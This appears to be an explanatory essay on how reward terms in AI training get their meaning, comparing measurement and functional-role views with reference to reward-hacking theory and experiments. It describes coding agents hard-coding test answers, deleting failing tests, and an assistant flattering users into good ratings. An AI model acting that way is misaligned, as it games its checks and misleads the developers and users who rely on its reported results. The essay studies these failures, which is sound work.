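# How reward and objective terms in AI systems get their meaning: measured quantity or functional role

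## What a reward term is and how a term can get its meaning

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, a scoring procedure assigns a number, called the reward, to what it did, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use these methods on game-playing programs, robots, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They also direct AI systems with written objectives, which use words such as "honest" or "helpful" instead of a number. An objective term is any component of these goals, whether a number or a word.

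The meaning of an objective term is less obvious than it looks. A score labeled "user approval" could mean the clicks that a web page records or the approval that those clicks are supposed to show. In the second case, the score can be wrong.

### The reinforcement learning loop

*Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, distinguishes between an agent and its environment. The agent is the learner, and it selects actions. The environment is everything outside the agent. The agent can affect the environment but cannot change it at will. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which is usually a trained neural network.

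A coding agent, for example, is a language model that writes and runs programs. Its developers give it a programming task and a test suite, a set of automatic checks that feed the program inputs and compare its outputs with listed answers. The policy produces an attempt one piece of text or one command at a time, and the suite runs when the attempt is complete. The reward function is the rule that returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The reward signal is the 1 or 0 that the learning algorithm receives for this attempt. The update is the resulting change to the network's internal weights. The loop then repeats with another task.

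In the standard mathematical statement, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives near the start of a long technical overview, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward from a starting state s₀:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the action, R is the reward function, and E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. For the coding agent, every reward before the last step is zero, so V is the probability that the suite passes.

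In an illustrative example, an honest policy writes code to solve each task. Its code is correct on 80% of tasks and passes the test suites for those tasks only. A hard-coding policy instead looks up the listed answers and writes a program that returns them. It passes 100% of the test suites, but its code is correct 0% of the time. The formula gives the hard-coding policy 1.0 and the honest policy 0.8, so it ranks hard-coding higher.

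The training update also favours hard-coding. A common kind of algorithm makes an attempt more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the model hard-codes in a share p of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.8 + 0.2p, and the share of correct code is 0.8(1 − p). A hard-coded attempt beats the average by 0.2(1 − p), while an honest attempt falls short of it by 0.2p on average, so training increases p. When p reaches one half, the average reward is 0.9 and the share of correct code is 0.4. But if the model never hard-codes, the update has no hard-coded attempt to strengthen, and p stays at zero.

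The suite is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for something the developers want but do not measure directly. Hard-coding is a form of specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, without tampering with the scoring process. According to a theorem on hackable proxies, even careful designers cannot always find a proxy without this weakness.

### Four things that "the reward" may name

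In ordinary talk about the coding agent, "the reward" can mean the code that scores attempts, the number received, what the developers want, or what the trained model pursues. These can easily differ. If the testing server crashes and sends a 0 for a correct program, the number is wrong even though the scoring code hasn't changed. If the developers forgot to test for negative inputs, the number can be exactly what the code prescribes and still not reflect what they want.

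Technical writers use the word in more than one of these ways. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a reward function r* represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, and a second reward function r̂ is the proxy that the agent optimises because those preferences are too complex to write down. Both are called "reward functions", although r* need not exist as code. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to get from the designer's preferences to a proxy. The method starts with a task description in natural language, derives the fundamental objectives, and finds measurable outcome variables that capture them. It then selects a representative subset of those variables that is easy to measure, uses them as the reward terms, and fits their weights by asking people for their preferences. For a coding agent, "working software" would be a fundamental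 objective and "tests passed" an outcome variable. The resulting reward terms are measurements, but they are included because they capture an objective.

*RDA* (2026), on automated reward design, has the cleanest separation. A designer gives an instruction I. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy, L(E, R). A score function S says how well that policy's behaviour meets the instruction. The designer's problem is to find

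R* ∈ argmax S(L(E, R), I)

or in words, a reward function whose trained policy best satisfies the instruction. Nothing in this definition requires R to resemble I. If a bonus for short functions happened to produce more correct programs than a bonus for correct programs, the bonus for short functions would be the right reward. (On the running example S would be 0.8 for the honest policy and 0 for hard-coding, whatever R had paid out.)

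That freedom carries a risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a textbook warning against rewarding subgoals, because the agent may achieve them without achieving the real goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent circles the goal at varying distances and collects reward indefinitely without finishing. In its main example, a misspecified reward leads an agent to loop forever at an instrumental goal, one that matters only as a means to the real goal. The paper also acknowledges that rewards for intermediate progress can speed up learning, which gives designers a reason to use them.

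It is harder to determine what the trained model pursues, because L(E, R) is only a policy, a way of behaving. A model that always hard-codes might be trying to pass tests, get a high score, or finish the task as quickly as possible, or it might have nothing that should be called a goal. Its behavior would be the same in each case on every training task. The states a model pursues also need not be the ones that earned it reward. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans has only expected value, as a step toward drinking it.

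Some well-known formulations merge these senses. Haas quotes the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard one in the field. On this hypothesis, all that we mean by an agent's goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number it receives, which merges the number delivered with the thing pursued. Haas also describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve, which merges the code with what the designers want. Both are reasonable ways to set up a theory, but they are poor starting points for asking whether the four things coincide in a particular system.

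Researchers disagree about where the reward is computed. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Murphy places it inside the agent, which compares its own state with an internal goal. Sutton and Barto's reason does not hold for a coding agent with permission to edit the test files. Such an agent could delete the failing tests. This would be reward tampering, which means changing the scoring process or its inputs so that the signal rises.

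### Meaning by measurement and meaning by role

Long before reward functions existed, philosophers of science asked a similar question about what fixes the meaning of terms such as "temperature". Scientists can measure temperature, but it seems to be more than any one measurement.

The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges broke down at those pressures. This gave him reason to wonder what a claim about pressure could mean when no instrument could measure it. In a 1927 book, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he answered that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Under this doctrine, called operationalism, "20 degrees" means that a certain thermometer, used in a certain way, reads 20. A different method of measurement gives a different concept,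 which strictly needs a different name. Bridgman let scientists keep a single name if two methods gave the same numbers wherever both applied, but only as a practical convenience.

Bridgman's caution applies to the coding agent. Suppose expert review is a second method of judging code. For programs that aren't hard-coded, the test suite and expert review both give 80%, and nobody would object to calling both results "correctness". For hard-coded programs, the suite gives 100% and expert review gives 0%. Developers who had looked only at the first kind of program would have used the same word for both results even where the methods disagree, which is the mistake he feared.

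But few people still defend operationalism as a full theory of meaning. Carl Hempel objected that it would endlessly multiply concepts of length, temperature and everything else, while science aims for a simple and unified account. Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and it makes no sense to ask whether it measures the right thing. This consequence bears directly on rewards. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context.

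The main alternative defines a term by its place in a theory. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave a general recipe. Start with a theory that introduces a new term, and state it using that term together with words people already understand. Replace the new term with a variable x. The term then names the one thing that makes the resulting description true:

τ = the unique x such that T[x]

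Lewis's own examples are hormones, which biologists can describe by what they regulate before chemists find their formulas, and the internal states of a machine. Temperature works the same way. Suppose our theory is that some quantity evens out between bodies in contact, lengthens a column of mercury as it rises, and melts ice at a fixed value. "Temperature" names whatever does all this, which in a gas turns out to be the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The thermometer, here the column of mercury, appears in only one clause of the theory, so a faulty thermometer doesn't change what "temperature" means.

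If nothing fits the description, the term names nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning materials gave off. Lewis allowed that an imperfect fit may count if it is close enough. He held that the term also names nothing if several things fit, since any choice among them would be arbitrary.

This last case can arise with rewards. Suppose the role is "the property of these programs that makes the suite pass". As long as all the programs are honest, both correctness and agreement with the listed answers fit that description. If we add to the theory that the property also makes programs work on users' own inputs, only correctness fits. A functional definition therefore settles nothing about a reward until someone specifies which theory supplies the role. The theory might be about how training works, how outcomes rank, or what the designers were trying to do.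 In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis extended the method to minds, defining a mental state as whatever occupies a certain causal role among stimuli, movements and other mental states. A trained model's goal, if it has one, could also be defined this way, though its role would differ from the reward's.

Psychologists reached a related position because they had to say what their tests measured. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered attributes, such as anxiety or intelligence, that no single measurement adequately defines. They called such an attribute a construct and held that its meaning comes from a "nomological network", the system of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observable facts. A test score has construct validity to the degree that it behaves as the network predicts for that attribute.

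In one of their examples, people first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch, but it proved more regular, and the kinetic theory later explained why it worked. By then, touch had become a marginal and rather bad indicator of temperature. Physicists now treat the temperature of the sun and that of a gas in a laboratory as the same quantity because theory connects them, although no single procedure measures both.

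Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching is the closest parallel to hard-coding. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, the test has poor validity for that purpose. A hard-coding policy is an extreme case of the second kind. Cronbach and Meehl also say that a thin network leaves a construct's meaning vague, and that two people with different networks can look at the same evidence and disagree about what a test measures. Both problems are much more likely with "helpful" than with "correct".

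### The role a part plays and the role it is supposed to play

"Role" can mean what a part actually does or what it is supposed to do, and only the second meaning allows for malfunction. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees. Its role in the first sense is to show 20 whatever the temperature, so it isn't malfunctioning. It is broken in the second sense because somebody made it to track temperature.

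Actual roles can account for some malfunctions if malfunction means departing from what such parts usually do. This definition covers one stuck thermometer among many good ones, but not a batch that left the factory stuck, because showing 20 is normal for that batch. It also misses a test suite that has strengthened hard-coding since the first day of training, which counts as malfunctioning only because of the developers' reason for installing it.

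An intended role can give a term its meaning only if someone had the intention and it was definite enough to cover the case in question. Developers who wanted "code that works" may never have considered whether a program that is correct but takes a week to run would count as working. Function-based theories of representation are attempts to explain where such standards come from, in both organisms and artefacts.

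Four views of reward terms follow from these choices. On the measurement view, the coding agent's reward means the quantity its measuring procedure returns, so the hard-coding policy has achieved the full reward. On the training-role view, the reward's content is only how it changes the model during training, so it contributed nothing to a policy that training never altered. On the preference-role view, the content is the ranking of outcomes or policies that the reward induces, which here puts hard-coding above honest work. On the purpose view, the reward means the correct code it was meant to track, so the hard-coding policy's perfect score falsely indicates that its code is correct.

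## The view that a reward means the quantity it measures

On the measurement view, a coding agent's reward for passing its test suite means passing that suite. The best argument for this is that the learning algorithm receives only a 1 or a 0, not the developers' hopes for the software or the label "correctness" on their dashboard. Two teams with opposite hopes who install the same suite will, apart from chance, train the same policy. Their hopes affect what the system learns only through their choice of suite.

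The measure is also public. Anyone who has the suite can rerun it and check the score, even if people never agree on whether the program is "good". *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a robot that collects empty cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A critic who thinks a rescue should count for more than three cans can dispute the −3.

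In Sutton and Barto's chapter, the reward signal defines the agent's goal. They describe a walking robot whose reward is proportional to its forward motion, and a maze robot that receives a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes. If the reward defines the goal, the first robot can achieve its goal by somersaulting forward, even if that doesn't count as walking.

### Rewards grounded in measured quantities

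Sutton has since argued that AI developers should rely on measurement much more than they do. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to the usual way of rewarding language models, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. They call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

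Their alternative is a grounded reward, a signal that arises from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's could be exam results, and a climate research agent's could be measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report on consequences. For example, a rating of a cake is grounded if it comes from someone who ate it, but not if it comes from an expert who prejudged it from the recipe.

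But a user who wants to get fit doesn't want a particular heart rate for its own sake, and different users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a way for users to steer the choice of measures. The reward function would be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. Given the goal "improve my fitness", it might return a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. Given "help me learn Spanish", it might return exam results. The user would also give feedback during learning, such as a satisfaction level, which would fine-tune how the network selects and combines the signals.

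Suppose the fitness reward initially counts only steps. The assistant persuades its user to take midnight walks, the step count rises, and the user sleeps badly and reports being unhappy. The feedback then shifts some weight from steps to sleep. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, where the top level optimises user feedback and the lower level optimises the grounded signals. They expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. They offer the scheme as one possible approach and report no experiment with it.

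At the lower level, the measurement view fits each version of the reward, which first meant steps and then a mixture of steps and sleep. The second version was better because it left the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can itself be treated as the single overall reward. On the measurement view, the reward at this higher level would mean reported satisfaction, and an assistant that flattered its user into glowing reports would have succeeded completely. Silver and Sutton compare adjusting the reward through feedback to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming them, and they concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

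### True reward and proxy

Theorists describe such failures by comparing the designers' true reward r* with the proxy r̂. A policy π has expected total reward J*(π) under r* and Ĵ(π) under r̂.

For the coding agent, the proxy r̂ counts passed suites and the true reward r* counts correct programs. The honest policy has Ĵ = 0.8 and J* = 0.8, while the hard-coding policy has Ĵ = 1.0 and J* = 0, so hard-coding ranks first on the proxy and last on the true reward. As a policy between these two hard-codes more often, its true reward falls four times as much as its proxy reward rises.

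This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives in its familiar form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Outside computing, for example, some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and rise in the rankings.

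### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could find a proxy that never misleads. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A tie under either function doesn't count as a reversal. If no pair of policies is reversed, the functions are unhackable, and improving a policy under one never makes it worse under the other.

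Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also requires the set of available policies to contain an open set (roughly, a policy and every small variation in its action probabilities). Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy is therefore hackable if it prefers some policies to others but leaves out anything that affects the true ranking.

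In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, the proxy is safe, because it never ranks two of the eight possible sets in the opposite order to the owner's values.

Once the robot can act at random, a policy that is worse for the owner can score higher on the proxy. A policy that cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 on the proxy. One that cleans the whole house with probability one quarter and otherwise does nothing is worth 0.75 to the owner and 0.5 on the proxy.

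The general argument works the same way. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises linearly under both reward functions. Any other policy therefore has the same value as the mixture at λ = α under the true reward and at λ = β under the proxy. For the kitchen policy, α is one third and β is zero. If α and β differ, any mixture with λ between them produces a reversal. Reversals are absent only if α equals β for every policy, and then the two functions give the same ranking.

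This proof needs a policy that can toss a coin once and stick to the result, but many policies choose again at each step. For these, Skalse and colleagues use visit counts, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. They show that small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every feasible direction. The policy's values under the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together in every direction only if one value is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. Otherwise, some small change to the policy raises its value under the proxy and lowers its value under the true reward.

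Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set. Requiring the policies to be almost free of randomness doesn't help either. But for a finite list of policies, as long as at least two differ in their visit counts, there is an informative, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, though it may be difficult to find. If the cleaning robot's proxy rewarded only cleaning the attic, even the eight definite sets would produce a reversal, since cleaning the attic would score higher than cleaning both other rooms.

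Real neural networks fall between these cases. A language model can vary its probabilities continuously, but it has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't make every small variation independently, and its policies need not contain an open set. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a simplified reward is safe and another where it isn't. The theorem is a strong reason to distrust proxies, but it doesn't prove that every proxy for a given language model is hackable.

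The definition is also very strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in reverse makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if its proxy undervalues solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard for a safe proxy clearly too restrictive and looks for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition that came out of this work, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

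The coding agent also fails this more lenient test. Under the honest reference policy, an attempt passes the test suite exactly when it is correct. Optimising the proxy then lowers the true reward from 0.8 to 0.

### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

A hackable proxy might still do little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines when the harm would be severe, and tries to calculate how much information a designer would have to supply to prevent it. Its main theorem gives a lower bound:

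I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. V† is the value below which performance counts as catastrophic. The small number v reflects the average and variation in how well the designers fare when a capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what they want. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome.

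Intuitively, D in the bound measures the information the designer must supply to pick out a safe outcome. But that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan with about 1/p alternatives. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

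Those figures depend heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. With the same p, the bound would reach millions of terabytes only if safe outcomes were so rare that picking one out took terabytes by itself. The paper argues that safe outcomes are realistically that rare, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

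The proof makes other strong assumptions. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores highest on the proxy. The designer sets the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and the reward depends only on outcomes. The true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward within known groups, but the groups are still independent of each other.

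The paper claims that its results apply to any objective from modern industrial development. It also acknowledges that developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed weights, which isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective. The paper leaves for future work whether such a model behaves as if it were. A third theorem shows that, under a mild condition, an agent can improve on the starting point by optimising even a proxy with very little information, if it does so gently enough. Silver and Sutton's scheme also departs from the assumptions, because user feedback keeps changing the reward function. The paper recommends research on such updating but doesn't prove that it averts catastrophe.

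### Measured cases of gaming

Neither theorem predicts how often agents will game a proxy in practice. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Alexander Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings. Optimising the proxies led to reward hacking in five of them.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) analyses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which language-model agents use a computer's command line. Its creators added text to the agents' prompts to elicit hacks. Of the runs with these prompts, agents earned the reward through an exploit in 3,632, or about 60%, and either solved the task properly or earned nothing in the other 2,378. This shows that agents can often exploit such scoring when encouraged to, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. The mix of tasks may also affect the figure.

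Each run in the dataset needs two labels, one for whether the environment gave the reward and one for whether an exploit earned it. The first label is the same for a successful exploit and an honest solution. The second is much harder to determine. A language model judging the runs caught 82% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs when it saw the agents' reasoning and the hacking prompt. When it saw only the commands and their outputs, it caught 44% at the same false alarm rate. This supports the claim that a measured reward is easier to check than the designers' purpose, though the dataset still needed the second label.

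### Can a measured reward be wrong?

On the measurement view, some rewards can be errors, such as the 0 from a crashed server. But a hard-coded program's perfect score can't be an error, because the program did pass every test. Yet developers would call this reward misspecified, and a reward can only be misspecified relative to something else it should have matched.

The word "proxy" and Goodhart's law raise the same difficulty. A test suite that has become a target is a bad measure of correctness, even though it still measures tests passed as well as before. Gillies's complaint that operationalism makes every method of measurement automatically valid therefore applies to rewards too.

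Sutton and Barto's chapter contains both ideas: the reward signal defines the agent's goal, but designers must also make sure that the rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished". The textbook therefore warns against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. That reward would still define the program's goal, even though it failed to indicate what the designers wanted.

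A defender of the measurement view can reply that this second content is what the designers want, not part of what the term means. The designers want correct programs, but the reward means tests passed. When we call the reward misspecified, we are criticising their choice of it. We can criticise a speed limit in the same way. Someone who drives at 49 kilometres per hour in thick fog obeys a limit of 50 but drives dangerously, and we can fault the limit for allowing this without supposing that "50 kilometres per hour" means "safe".

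The formal definition of hackability fits this reply well. The definition is symmetric, so swapping the two reward functions makes no difference. It doesn't make either function a representation of the other, and the people applying it decide which one to call "true".

The reply shows that the measurement view is coherent, but it also limits what the view can explain. Suppose the developers discover the hard-coding and add hidden tests. On the measurement view, they have replaced one reward with another that has a different meaning. They would more naturally say that they improved the same reward. The defender can accept this as a loose way of talking, much as Bridgman let scientists keep one name for two methods of measurement. But to explain why the developers added those particular tests, the defender must appeal to their wish for correct code, which the view excludes from the reward's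 meaning.

The view has more trouble with written objectives. It gives the word "helpful" in a specification no meaning until the developers choose a grader (the program, model or person whose judgment becomes the reward signal), because until then there is no procedure for measuring it. The word then means whatever the grader scores highly, so changing the grader changes the meaning, even if the developers switched because the old one kept mistaking flattery for help. A language model may also read the specification itself. The reward is then no longer the only way the developers' intentions can reach the system, so the argument from what the algorithm receives is much weaker.

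## The view that a reward means what it does to the model in training

On the training-role view, a reward gets its meaning from what the learning algorithm does with it. The usual methods for training language models use the reward, which is a number, to scale a change to the network's weights. The network never needs this number as an input, and the algorithm discards it after the change, so only its effect on the weights remains after training.

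Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, drew two conclusions from this in 2022. First, he predicted that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal above everything else. Second, he argued that a reward acts as a schedule of reinforcement, strengthening some of the network's habits and weakening others, rather than expressing how good an outcome is. The training-role view depends only on the second conclusion, because a model could pursue reward even if rewards were only a way of changing models.

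### How a reward enters the update

Let x be a task and y the model's whole response to it. The model writes y with probability π_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the network's weights. The aim is again the highest expected reward, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write as

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

The algorithm repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises this average, θ ← θ + η∇J(θ). Here η is the step size and ∇J(θ) lists how fast J rises with each weight. Since the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, we can write this list as

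∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

This is the policy gradient. The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely, and it depends only on the network, the task and the response. The reward is a single number that multiplies this direction. A reward of 2 doubles the step, a reward of 0 cancels it, and a negative reward reverses it. The formula doesn't include why the response earned its score, or any better responses that the model didn't write.

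Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, replaces the raw reward with an advantage. The model writes several responses to the same task. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the population standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

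Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at a task and two pass the test suite. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If the developers instead give 10 for a pass and 9 for a failure, the mean rises to 9.5, but the standard deviation and the advantages stay the same. Training therefore discourages a failure that earns 9 as much as one that earns 0. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and there is no update, whether all four attempts failed or all four passed by hard-coding the answers.

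The same reward can also have different effects in different groups. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73, while with 1, 1, 1, 0, each passing attempt has +0.58, so a pass has three times the effect when it is the only one. This is some evidence against the idea that a 1 just measures how good the program is. It isn't decisive, because an algorithm could use only part of the information in a meaningful score.

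### What training strengthens

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the press, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, so training strengthens the robot's habits of dealing with trash. Even if the robot later learns that the button triggers these updates and could press it itself, that knowledge gives it no reason to want the button pressed. Turner proposes replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests pleasure.

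Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as for pursuing reward itself. Turner is replying to the objection that training should produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for pursuing reward, the goal and red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that mainly pursue it. These examples show that selection alone doesn't make an agent pursue reward, but they don't show how likely an agent is to do so.

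By 2025, language models were often hard-coding answers to tests, and some readers took this as a refutation. Turner answered that they were confusing specification gaming with optimising reward, because both are called "reward hacking". An agent optimises reward if it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, and would choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. An agent that hard-codes answers is gaming its specification, but it does not necessarily optimise reward. It could have a habit of making tests pass and be indifferent to the reward it receives for doing so.

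Turner did withdraw one argument, although his second conclusion doesn't depend on it. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if thoughts about reward were reinforced early in training, and that an agent wouldn't yet know what reward was at that stage. This fits a robot that starts with no knowledge. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts, so it may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

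### What a reward is "about"

If a reward is only a schedule of reinforcement, its label should make no difference. Lang, Pope and Grietzer explored this idea in a short dialogue prompted by Turner's argument. Lang, playing devil's advocate, imagined an agent that earns reward for winning a partly cooperative board game against real people. The people cooperate only with friendly agents, and unfriendly agents lose. The reward function checks only who won, but the agent still learns to be friendly.

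A critic could say that such an agent is friendly only as a means of winning and will stop being friendly once it has enough power. Lang replied, still as devil's advocate, that the learning process reinforces friendly behaviour equally whether it is a means or an end, and that the trained agent need not reason about which of its habits are means. Lang himself was more sceptical, because people are generally social but powerful people often lose much of their morality.

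Pope extended the example by supposing that the developers replace the reward for winning with a reward for winning and being nice. Since every winner in this game is nice, each possible game earns the same reward as before, and training proceeds identically. The replacement changes only what the reward is "about", which Pope concluded is a "hanging reference" with no basis in how the reward function works.

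He also denied any deep boundary between the reward function and the environment. If the other players ensure that only nice behaviour earns reward, one could count them as part of the reward function. Grietzer thought the boundary was still useful to programmers trying different combinations of reward and environment, but agreed that the schedule of reinforcement is what matters, and that it depends on both. Pope added that reinforcement also depends on exploration, meaning which actions the agent tries. Even a very rewarding drug that is easy to get reinforces nothing in an agent that never takes it.

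For the coding agent, a test suite can reinforce hard-coding only if the reward function accepts hard-coded programs, the environment lets the agent find the listed answers, and the agent at some point tries using them. If the agent never tries them, a reward for passing the suite may produce exactly the same updates as a reward for correct code.

But Pope's two rewards are equivalent only because he assumes that winning always requires niceness. If new players can be bullied, the reward for winning will reinforce bullying and the other reward won't. A defender of the training-role view must therefore choose between two versions. In the first, a reward's content is the effect it actually had, so the two rewards had the same content until the new players arrived. In the second, its content includes the effects it would have had in other games, so the two rewards differed from the start, but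 only because one function checks for niceness and the other doesn't. The second version is more plausible, and it includes much of the measurement view, because what a reward would reinforce in a new situation depends on what it measures there.

### Training on random and incorrect rewards

If what a reward measures mattered little, a reward that measured nothing might still improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five reward functions and kept everything else constant. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

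| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Even if most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, that would not explain the gain, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so most of the answers it discouraged would have been right too.

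Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO. The algorithm updates the model several times from each batch of responses, and clipping keeps the model from moving too far from the version that generated them. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has risen by more than 20%, updates that would raise it further have no effect, but updates that would lower it still apply. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse applies. With random rewards, the upward and downward updates would otherwise cancel on average, so clipping leaves a pull back towards the starting probability.

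The pull depends on a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.02 is pulled down if its probability rises above 0.024 and pulled up if it falls below 0.016. A token that starts at 0.85 can only be pulled up, because its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Over many batches, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, though a few runs still improved by chance.

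Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code in its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to as much as 95.6%. This model's answers were more likely to be correct when they included code, but that wasn't true for other models. The last column below shows how overall accuracy changed when Shao and colleagues forced each untrained model to start its answer by saying it would use Python.

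| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | −21.6 |

Random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and made some of them worse. Rewarding only the format of an answer lowered the accuracy of OLMo2-7B-SFT, but accuracy rose by 8.9 points when Shao and colleagues also required the answer to contain no Python. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same requirement eliminated the gain from the format reward.

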